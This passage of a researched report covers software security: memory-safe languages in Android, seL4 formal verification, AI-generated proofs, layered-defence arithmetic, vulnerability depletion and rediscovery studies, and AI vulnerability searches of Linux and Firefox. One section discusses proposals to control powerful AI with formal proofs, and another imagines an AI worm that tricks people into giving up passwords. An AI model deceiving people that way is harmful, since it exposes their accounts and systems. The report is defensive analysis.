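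A memory-safe language checks this for the programmer. In the same situation, a program written in Java or Rust compares the position with the length before it writes, and stops because the seventeenth character doesn't fit. The stranger can still crash the program but can't take it over this way. Use-after-free errors need a different remedy. Java releases a piece of memory only when the program can no longer reach it. Rust gives each piece of memory one owner, and its compiler rejects any code that could use the memory after the owner has released it.

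Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019. The security company ThreatDown gives the counts of memory errors for 2019 and 2022, and Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* gives the 2022 share. Google projected the 2024 count from the 27 flaws counted by September. The 2025 share is from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The last column is calculated from the other two.

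| Year | Memory errors | Share of all Android flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% | about 160 |
| 2024 | 36 | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | – | below 20% | – |

Memory errors fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, but the total number of flaws fell by only about half because other kinds increased. Harm probably fell by more than half, since Google finds that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws, easier to reach remotely and more likely to attract attackers.

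Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a very small sample, and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But even if Google had missed five more, the density would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than in C and C++. The result is more impressive because about 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can switch off some of the checks for tasks such as controlling hardware.

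Writing code in Rust, a safer language, did not slow Google's developers down. They undid medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Google compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers, but teams may have chosen Rust for the tasks that suited it best.

Memory safety would not have prevented two of the worst flaws described earlier. Log4j is written in Java and WordPress in PHP, and both languages manage memory for the programmer. Log4j fetched and ran an attacker's code through a feature its developers had built.

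### Why old code grows safer

Google left most of Android's C and C++ in place, and the amount of it even grew, yet memory errors became rarer. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. People gradually find and fix the flaws in a piece of code, so if nobody adds new ones, the number left falls by the same proportion each year. If λ is the average lifetime of a flaw, the share that survives for t years is:

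e^(−t/λ)

Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, which gives new code 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured across open-source projects in 2022, the figure is 3.4.

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 memory errors that last 2.5 years on average, and developers add about 400 a year and remove about 400, so the total stays level. If they write all new code in a memory-safe language and only repair the old code, about 670 errors remain after one year and 135 after five. If they write only half the new code in that language, about 570 remain after five years, and the total eventually settles at 500. Writing all new code safely therefore gives developers most of the benefit without rewriting the old code, which for an operating system would take years and introduce new mistakes.

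Researchers can measure lifetimes only for flaws that somebody eventually found, so a flaw that nobody knew how to find doesn't appear in the average, however old it is. AI search has begun to find flaws that people had missed in C code. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run that found 948 ways for an ordinary user to gain more control of a Linux computer than they should have. Some of these may be in recent code, since Linux changes constantly, but old code could still contain far more flaws than the half-life implies.

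The number of fixes in Android's own updates jumped in the same month, from 25 in October 2026 (Arghire, *Android’s October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) to more than 200 in November (Arghire, *Android’s November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). These totals include all kinds of flaws, so they don't show whether the share of memory errors has kept falling.

Developers can also replace only the old code that strangers can reach most easily. Google has rewritten the parts of its Chromium browser that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that Google similarly added a Rust component to a phone's modem instead of rewriting the whole system. For programs that nobody will rewrite, Saxe suggests altering the compiled program so that it checks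 for memory corruption whenever it moves from one state to another. This method is imperfect because someone has to guess which moves the original programmers intended, but Saxe thinks AI can help.

### Proving a kernel correct

Formal verification goes further than memory safety by proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what every other program may do, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible.

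The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code can do only what its specification allows. Researchers can then prove security properties of the specification, which is simpler than the code, and these properties carry over to the code. They rely on invariants, which are statements that no operation can make false. Suppose the kernel has 30 operations, and the invariant is that no program can write to memory without permission. Researchers prove that this is true when the kernel starts and that each of the 30 operations keeps it true. It is then true after any sequence of operations, so nobody has to examine the sequences one by one.

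The seL4 project has proved that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some versions, it has also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, and that one application can't change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission. These proofs rule out buffer overflows and several other kinds of flaw at once.

They also depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. The main ones are:

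- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards can, do not overwrite the kernel.
- For secrecy only, the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers know this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

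Rowhammer breaks the assumption about hardware, and Spectre leaks secrets through timing.

In more than 15 years of testing and using the kernel, nobody has found a case where its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code departed from the specification. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. This is good evidence that proofs work and that flaws remain in the code they don't cover.

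The obstacle was the labor that proofs required. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The proofs now run to about 200,000 lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Changes and new hardware also need new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, did not finish the proof of secrecy for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026.

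### How AI changed the cost

Zhang and colleagues trained a small AI model to write proofs for seL4, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The previous best was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. People had already stated the theorems and supplied the definitions and earlier results the model needed, so the experiment tests only part of a verifier's job.

By October 2026, AI was doing much more of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted each library's existing fuzzing tests into statements that the program would not crash on any input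 of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then proved the statements.

A proof covers every possible input, while a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them, since the number of possible 100-byte inputs alone has 241 digits. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. But they establish much less about each library than the seL4 proofs do about seL4, because a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer or show a file to the wrong person.

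Google DeepMind followed in November with work on the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging but not the rest of Signal's library.

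When proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is getting the specification right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, and although their company sells verification services, the logic is easy to check. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. Any proof checker would accept the proof, and only someone who reads the specification would notice that it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

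Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that experts used to catch such mistakes because verified systems were rare and other researchers examined them closely. Keles thinks AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those experts can read. Verifying compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler or a model of the programming language, but someone still has to check the models of the processor and the operating system. Keles would name the specific property proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

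### Provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed using proofs to control powerful AI. Advanced AI would do the hard work of finding proofs, and a simple program that people can trust would check them. Software would carry a proof that it met human requirements. Tamper-resistant hardware would allow an action only after checking that it complied with a formal specification. Since it is hard to prove things about a neural network, researchers would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

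Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no intelligence, however great, can do what is mathematically impossible. If that carried over to real systems, it would answer the worry that more capable attackers will keep finding new flaws, because a proof that an attack is impossible holds however capable the attacker is.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes that formal proof carries over from software to the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. Dickson thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need a precise model of what it does in a human body and far more detailed measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can make. Anyone can recheck a proof about a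 program on their own computer, but a proof about a machine applies only while the machine matches its description, so someone has to keep inspecting the machine.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help enough in time. AI has since made software proofs far easier to produce, but Dickson's objections are mostly about models and measurements of the physical world, which easier proofs don't provide.

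A more modest version of the proposal avoids some of these objections. Developers could prove that a DNA synthesiser's software lets it make only sequences on an approved list, which would remove one way to misuse the machine. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and guards would have to stop anyone from replacing the software.

### Preconditions and unwritten rules

The same difficulty arises in ordinary software. In Saxe's example of the hijacked website, the proof applies only to safe data, but the program treats everything it downloads as safe.

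A developer could make the program check the data before running it. By Rice's theorem, no check can judge every possible download correctly, so a check that blocks all harmful data would also block some harmless data. The developer could instead try to prove that nobody can take over the website. That requires the code for the website and for everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Saxe doubts that anyone can do this completely, because modern programs are parts of larger systems whose owners don't share code with one another.

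Unwritten rules are a problem even when a developer controls the whole system. In Saxe's hospital example, the software wrongly shows certain patient records to nurse practitioners. If an AI system worked out the specification from the code, it would probably include this access as a rule and then prove that the software follows it. The proof would make the mistake look deliberate. Someone who knows the hospital's rules has to notice the error, and in some cases people must first decide what the rule should be.

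### The arithmetic of layers

When designers can't rule out a flaw, they can put several defences in an attacker's way, so that a flaw in one isn't enough to let the attacker through. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Lohn (2026) asks how well this works if AI lets attackers make huge numbers of attempts. Today's automated attacks usually repeat the same technique, so a defence that stops one attempt stops them all, but AI could make each attempt different.

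Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past one layer, n the number of layers and N the number of attempts. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Suppose each layer lets through one attempt in ten and attackers make a million attempts.

| Layers | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
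|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 1 | 63% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 1% |

Each extra layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts. If attackers go from a million attempts to a billion, defenders can offset that thousandfold increase with three more layers. Each layer can be quite weak, so defenders don't have to know which flaws it contains.

All this depends on the layers being independent. Lohn's model doesn't include flaws that layers share, but their effect can be calculated. If two of the six layers use the same component, and whatever gets past one gets past the other, they count as one layer and the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 10. If the six layers form three such pairs, it rises to 1,000, and if all six share the component, to 100,000.

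Rare shared flaws also matter. Suppose the layers are independent except that they all run on the same operating system, and one attempt in 10,000 bypasses every layer by exploiting a flaw in that system. About 100 of every million attempts then succeed, whether there are six layers or sixty. Beyond a certain point, defenders gain more by moving one layer to a different operating system than by adding several more layers on the same one.

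Even separate teams make similar mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program from the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Removing a whole kind of flaw therefore helps layered defences too. Vander Stoep notes that attackers chain memory errors together to get past defences, including those meant to make such errors useless. A layer did work as intended against the single flaw in Android's Rust code. Android's memory manager puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, which made the flaw impossible to exploit.

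Attackers who learn from failure are harder to stop. In another of Lohn's models, an attacker who breaks a layer once can always get past it again. With six layers that each let through one attempt in ten, such an attacker expects about 54 failures before breaking them all, instead of about a million attempts. The layers can then only delay the attacker until someone notices. If defenders detect 5% of attempts, the attacker has about a 6% chance of going undetected through all 54 failures, so at least one of a hundred such attackers would almost certainly succeed.

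More and stronger layers can still work. In Lohn's example, 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break, with the same 5% detection rate, keep the chance of a breach by 100,000 learning attackers below 5%. Doubling the number of layers lowers that chance to roughly one in a hundred million. The model assumes that defenders repair every broken layer once they catch an attacker, but it leaves out the benefit of also shutting out other attackers who had found the same flaw.

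### Separation and redundancy

Defenders can also reduce the damage a successful attacker does. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers on one network, and an unknown flaw lets anyone who reaches one of them take over the rest. Dividing the network into 20 equal groups that can't reach each other cuts the damage from one break-in to 50 computers, even though the flaw is still there.

The benefit disappears if the attacker can enter all 20 groups in the same way, or if the barriers contain the flaw. Faghani's simulated segmentation, which helped less than faster repair, weakened the links between systems without cutting them. Because barriers can have flaws, a small, verified kernel such as seL4 is especially useful as one. With seL4, a car maker could run the entertainment system and the brakes on the same computer, and a flaw in the entertainment system would not give an attacker control of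 the brakes as long as the proof's assumptions held.

Separation also helps against attacks that exploit no software flaw. Saxe imagines an AI worm that persuades people to hand over their passwords, then uses those passwords to spread. If each password opens only a small part of a system, the worm has to deceive many more people to do the same damage.

Redundancy means keeping spare copies or alternatives, so that losing one isn't a disaster. It works very well against accidents. If three computers vote on every decision and each fails at random one time in a thousand, at least two fail together only about three times in a million. Against an attacker, three identical computers may be no better than one, because the same exploit works on all of them.

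In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through the network of the shipping company Maersk. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that Maersk had about 150 servers that held the records of its users and their access rights, and each could act as a backup for the others. Because they were all connected, the malware wiped every one it could reach. A single copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network.

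Offline copies like this one protect against destruction, whatever flaw the attacker used. They don't prevent theft and can make it easier, since every extra copy of a secret is another place someone could steal it from.

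## Whether finding and fixing used up vulnerabilities before AI search

Defenders had been finding and fixing vulnerabilities one at a time for decades before AI search. If that work can use up the supply of vulnerabilities, records from those years should show the supply shrinking. Two studies from the 2000s looked for such a decline in operating systems and reached different conclusions.

### What depletion would look like

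Nobody can count the latent stock directly, but the rate at which people find flaws gives a clue. Reliability engineers use a formula for this, the Goel–Okumoto model of 1979, which assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to turn up next. If a release ships with N flaws and searchers find each remaining one at a rate b, the expected rate of discovery at time t is:

N·b·e^(−bt)

The table shows three releases that all start at a rate of 30 finds a year.

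| Flaws at release, N | Rate b, per year | Found in year 1 | Found in year 3 | Found in year 5 | Share of stock found in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 26 | 14 | 8 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 30 | 28 | 26 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.5% |

The number of flaws found each year falls noticeably within a few years if the stock starts at 100, and barely changes if it starts at 10,000. With 1,000, searchers have removed a seventh of the stock, but a yearly count of about 30 varies by five or six through chance alone, which is enough to hide a fall from 30 to 26. A flat rate therefore suggests that the stock is too large for the searching to have made a noticeable difference, but it can't show that the stock is infinite.

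### Rescorla's four operating systems

Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which people found flaws, using the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. ICAT didn't record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. In one test, Rescorla followed a single release of each of four operating systems to see whether people found fewer flaws per quarter as it aged.

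| Release | Flaws | Change in finds per quarter, each quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 (August 1996) | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 (May 1996) | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 (March 2000) | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 (August 2000) | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the true rate were constant. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all four are well above that. Fitting the Goel–Okumoto curve instead of a straight line gave no significant result either, and the Windows data were so irregular that the fitting procedure failed.

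Rescorla also grouped flaws from many programs by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000. At first, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. The 2000 group narrowly missed significance, then narrowly reached it after Rescorla filled in some missing version numbers. He took this sensitivity to small data changes as a sign that the trends were artefacts. Pooling all 1,391 flaws, and ignoring several biases that exaggerate depletion, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. The most serious flaws seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

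Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and that publishing flaws might then do more harm than good. Let p be the chance that an attacker would later find the same flaw independently. C_pub is the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and C_priv is the extra cost of attacks made while only the attacker knows of the flaw. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if:

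p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks would cost $10 million and private ones another $2 million, p has to exceed 83%. But if the stock of vulnerabilities is so large that finding them barely reduces it, p is close to zero. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery, though the argument covered only routine finds, not research into new kinds of vulnerability.

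Failing to detect a decline doesn't show that there was none. Three of the four trends point downwards, and Red Hat's is steep. Its fitted rate drops from start to finish of the 11 quarters of data by more than six finds per quarter, when the average was below five. If that trend was real, people had nearly stopped finding flaws in Red Hat 7.0 by 2003, but 51 flaws are too few to distinguish it from chance. Windows NT is better evidence for Rescorla's view, because people were finding flaws in it at least as fast after nearly seven years as when it was new.

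### The OpenBSD study

In their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested the same question on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if even this team couldn't reduce its stock of flaws, less careful developers presumably couldn't either.

"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" tracked flaws in OpenBSD from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through 14 later versions over 7.5 years. It combined OpenBSD's own list of flaws with four public databases, and used old versions of the source code to establish when each flaw was introduced. Of the 140 flaws reported in that period, 87 were already in version 2.3.

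People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the decline was slow. It became statistically significant only after six years, and half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to be found. Earlier work by Ozment alone, using less data, had suggested that depletion began sooner and went faster.

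Old flaws mattered a great deal to OpenBSD's security because most of its code was old. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first. New code still added flaws, and there was no clear sign that the developers were making fewer mistakes per line.

Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models, and only one, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted acceptably. Its expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 of 129. That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the standard form of Musa's model has no upper limit on the total number of finds, even though the rate keeps falling.

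### Why the results differ

Data quality may partly explain why Rescorla found so little depletion, because random errors in the dates could have blurred a real decline. The dates also had a systematic error. People who reported a flaw often tested only recent versions, so ICAT could list a flaw from 1996 as if it dated from 2000. Ozment and Schechter avoided this by reading the source code. But this error can't explain Rescorla's result, because it makes depletion look stronger than it was, as Ozment accepts in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005).

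The short period of data is a better explanation for two of the four systems. Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD and Red Hat, and three years of data on OpenBSD would not have shown a significant decline either. But this doesn't explain the results for Windows NT and Solaris, which Rescorla followed for almost as long as Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD.

The systems also differed. OpenBSD's developers audited their code before the study began and kept looking for flaws during it. They may have depleted their system's stock of vulnerabilities, while other developers hardly reduced theirs.

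A larger problem is that neither study measured how hard people were searching. Ozment points out that reliability models need time measured in effort, such as hours of testing, and that calendar months will do only if effort is constant. If the stock of vulnerabilities falls from 100 to 50 while the number of searchers doubles, they will find flaws as fast as before, and the data will show no depletion. If half the searchers lose interest while the stock stays at 100, finds will halve, and the data will falsely show depletion. So the stock in Windows NT could have shrunk even though the rate of finds was flat, and the stock in OpenBSD could have hardly shrunk even though the rate fell.

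Effort does seem to vary. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related server. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people writing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more reports may have drawn in more people. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

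A longer follow-up, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, doesn't settle the question. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, with 263 flaws, and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, later releases contained fewer known flaws per line. But newly written code was sometimes better and sometimes worse than before, so they credit the improvement more to continual repair than to better programming.

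Their measure, as they partly acknowledge, makes recent releases look safer than they are because it counts only flaws that someone has already found. Suppose that every release contained 100 flaws and that searchers found them evenly over ten years. By 2020, a release from 2010 would have 100 known flaws, one from 2015 would have 50 and one from 2019 would have ten, even though all three were equally flawed. Shi and colleagues found that a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws had lasted more than 7.3 years before a fix, so the measure could also undercount flaws in releases well before the last few.

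### What rediscovery says about the size of the stock

How often two people find the same flaw is a clue to how many flaws a program has, and it doesn't depend on a trend over time. If searchers have found 100 of a program's 200 flaws, a newcomer who finds one at random will find a known flaw half the time. If they have found 100 of 10,000, that drops to 1%. Frequent rediscovery therefore suggests that a program has few flaws. Ozment found that Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws, and used this argument against Rescorla.

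Two larger studies appeared in 2017. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written for the US research organisation RAND, analysed 207 vulnerabilities from a private group's collection of exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the main results. (The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to report flaws it has found.) The chance that someone else would find and publish a given flaw in the collection was under 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% in a year. Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

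*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, and counted how often two parties reported the same one to the software's developer.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
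| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures. The original abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2017), *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then found that some of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint conference session, Herr and Ablon warned that the rediscovery rate can vary greatly with the length of time examined. RAND's rates for the same collection range from under 1% to 40%, depending on the period. But time doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, because after three months RAND's rate was under 1%, while the rates in the other study were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

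The difference in the kinds of flaws studied probably explains more of the gap. RAND's flaws came from a group that built working exploits and kept them secret, and such a group has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues counted serious flaws that anyone reported, including ones that were easy to find. If so, both rates can be right. Fixing a reported flaw then takes away something ordinary attackers might well have found, but does much less to hinder a skilled group that collects obscure flaws.

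Rediscoveries also come in clusters. More than 60% of those in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it independently within days of each other in 2014. Something such as a new tool or news of a similar flaw may have led both to look there. The records exaggerate the clustering, though, because few people report a flaw after its developer has fixed it. They also miss some rediscoveries, including Heartbleed, because OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher.

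### Estimating the stock from an overlap

Ecologists use overlaps to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture–recapture, works for vulnerabilities if two teams search the same code separately. If one team finds n1 flaws, the other finds n2, and m are the same, the estimated stock is:

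N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the teams find 400 and 300 flaws, with 60 in common. The second team found 60 of the first team's 400, or 15%. If its 300 flaws are also 15% of all flaws, the total is 2,000. Together, the teams found 640 different flaws, so about 1,360 remain unfound. The overlap could easily be a dozen higher or lower by chance, which would put the total anywhere from about 1,700 to 2,500.

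Correlation between the searchers causes a much larger error. Suppose there are really 2,000 flaws, 500 easy to find and 1,500 hard.

| | Easy flaws (500) | Hard flaws (1,500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team finds | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Second team finds | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Both teams find | 135 | 5 | 140 |

Within each group the teams search independently, but both find mostly easy flaws, so their findings overlap far more than they would if all flaws were equally easy to find. The formula now gives 400 × 300 / 140, or about 857. The teams have found 560 different flaws, so they would conclude that about 300 remain, when the true number is 1,440. Another 1,000 flaws of a kind that neither team could recognise would not change the estimate.

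The formula instead overestimates the stock if the teams divide the code between them, because their finds will overlap little even if there are few flaws. Prompt repair also causes overestimates. If developers fix everything the first team finds before the second team starts, the overlap is zero and the formula gives an infinite stock. Estimates from real bug reports are subject to both errors, since searchers favour the same easy flaws and developers fix flaws before others can report them. A rediscovery rate of 12.7% is therefore good evidence that the stock of serious, reportable flaws was not effectively infinite, but a poor basis for estimating its size.

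### Why each further flaw costs more

The Goel–Okumoto model treats all flaws as equally easy to find. In 1999 Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball showed that when some flaws in a large system turn up every few minutes and others once in a century, testing removes the common ones quickly and the rest slowly.

Suppose a flaw causes failures at an average rate E, and developers fix it the first time it does. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−Et), so its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is E·e^(−Et). This peaks at about 0.37/t, when E = 1/t. After 1,000 hours of testing, a flaw that causes a failure every ten hours is almost certainly gone, while one that causes a failure every million hours is almost certainly still there but rarely causes trouble. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that cause one about every 1,000 hours.

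If a system has flaws of every degree of difficulty, its failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent testing. Testing for 10,000 hours instead of 1,000 makes failures ten times rarer. If every flaw showed up once every 1,000 hours on average, as in the Goel–Okumoto model, the same extra testing would make failures about 8,000 times rarer.

OpenBSD fits this slower pattern. Its rate of reports roughly halved in 7.5 years. Under Musa's logarithmic model, in which the rate also eventually falls as 1/t, it would take about 14 more years to halve again. Under an exponential decline through the same two points, it would take about seven.

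Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found a similar pattern in 2020 when they measured fuzzing on nearly 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two. If it doubles each time, finding ten more flaws in a day takes 1,024 times as many machines.

This means defenders need a great deal of effort to find the last few flaws, but so do attackers who use the same method. If every doubling of effort finds one more flaw, an attacker who puts in a hundredth of the defender's effort so far can expect to find about 0.014 new flaws. Thorough fuzzing can therefore protect a program well, even if many flaws remain. But an attacker who put that same effort into each of 1,000 equally well-tested programs could expect to find about 14 flaws, and would find more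 in programs that nobody had tested.

A new search method can undo this protection, since people who read code find flaws that fuzzers miss. Ozment notes that new techniques can cause sudden bursts of discoveries, which the reliability models handle poorly.

### The yearly count of zero-days in use

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that attackers exploited before a patch was public. For 2025, the latest full year, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues count 90 in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026). Earlier figures come from Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024) and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025).

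| Year | Earlier figure | Figure in the March 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 106 | – |
| 2022 | 63 | – |
| 2023 | 97, later 98 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | – | 90 |

Google raised its counts for 2023 and 2024 as more incidents from those years came to light. The 2026 report lists 2023 as the record year, which conflicts with the earlier figure of 106 for 2021, so Google may have revised the 2021 figure or changed how it counts. Either way, the annual count has shown no lasting decline since 2021, despite defenders' fixes.

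A small stock of flaws with a steady inflow would also produce a steady count, so the count doesn't prove that the supply is endless. In Faghani's model, the discovery rate eventually matches the rate at which new flaws are introduced, so we can't infer from it how many are left.

Google's count is an even less direct measure of the stock of vulnerabilities, because it counts those that attackers use, not those they could find. An attacker with a working exploit doesn't need another until defenders fix the flaw. If there were ten times as many vulnerabilities, attackers might still use about 90 a year.

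Attackers may also need more flaws because defences have improved. Charrier and colleagues report that several attacks in 2025 combined three or more vulnerabilities, partly because phones have become harder to break into. Suppose attackers carry out 30 operations a year that need two flaws each. If better defences force them to use three, the number of flaws used rises from 60 to 90 even though the number of operations stays the same.

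The total can also stay steady while vulnerabilities become scarcer in particular products. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far less than in 2021 and 2022, while business software and equipment reached a record 48%. Browser makers may have made their products harder to exploit, and attackers may have moved to easier targets, including 20 suppliers with just one exploited zero-day each. But Charrier and colleagues also think attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks may be missing from the count.

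The effort needed to find the next flaw would be a better sign of depletion than the number of flaws in use. Before studying OpenBSD, Schechter proposed a market for unreported flaws, on the theory that the price would approximate the labour needed to find one. Some buyers publish their offers, and Herr and colleagues mention bounties of several million dollars for flaws in critical software such as Apple's iOS. Such prices suggest that usable flaws in iOS are hard to find, but they also reflect how much buyers want to get into iPhones. Most companies that buy vulnerabilities don't share their prices, as Ozment and Schechter noted, so researchers have no long public record to check for a rise.

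## What AI searches since 2025 show about the remaining stock

AI searches can give a better record of effort than prices do, because the companies running them sometimes publish what they spent. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its November 2026 run on the Linux kernel, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws it confirmed and wrote a patch for. If a second run on the repaired kernel cost $5,000 a flaw, that would be a good sign that the stock was shrinking. There is no second run yet, but several teams have searched the same software with better models or methods.

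What each search shows about the remaining stock depends on whether it found more flaws than a weaker search of the same code, and whether those flaws were of known kinds. If a stronger search adds little, the stock may be nearly exhausted. If it adds many flaws of known kinds, the stock is larger than the earlier search suggested but could still be finite. New kinds of flaw would support the view that the stock grows with the searcher's ability.

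### Firefox

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April 2026.

Better tooling contributed to the increase, along with the stronger model. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers fixed the first flaws reported by Anthropic, then built a harness, which is software that lets a model write and run tests to check whether a suspected bug is real. They ran many copies at once, each searching one file. Even with Opus 4.6, this found many more previously unknown bugs. Mozilla credits both the models and the harness but gives no figures that separate their effects.

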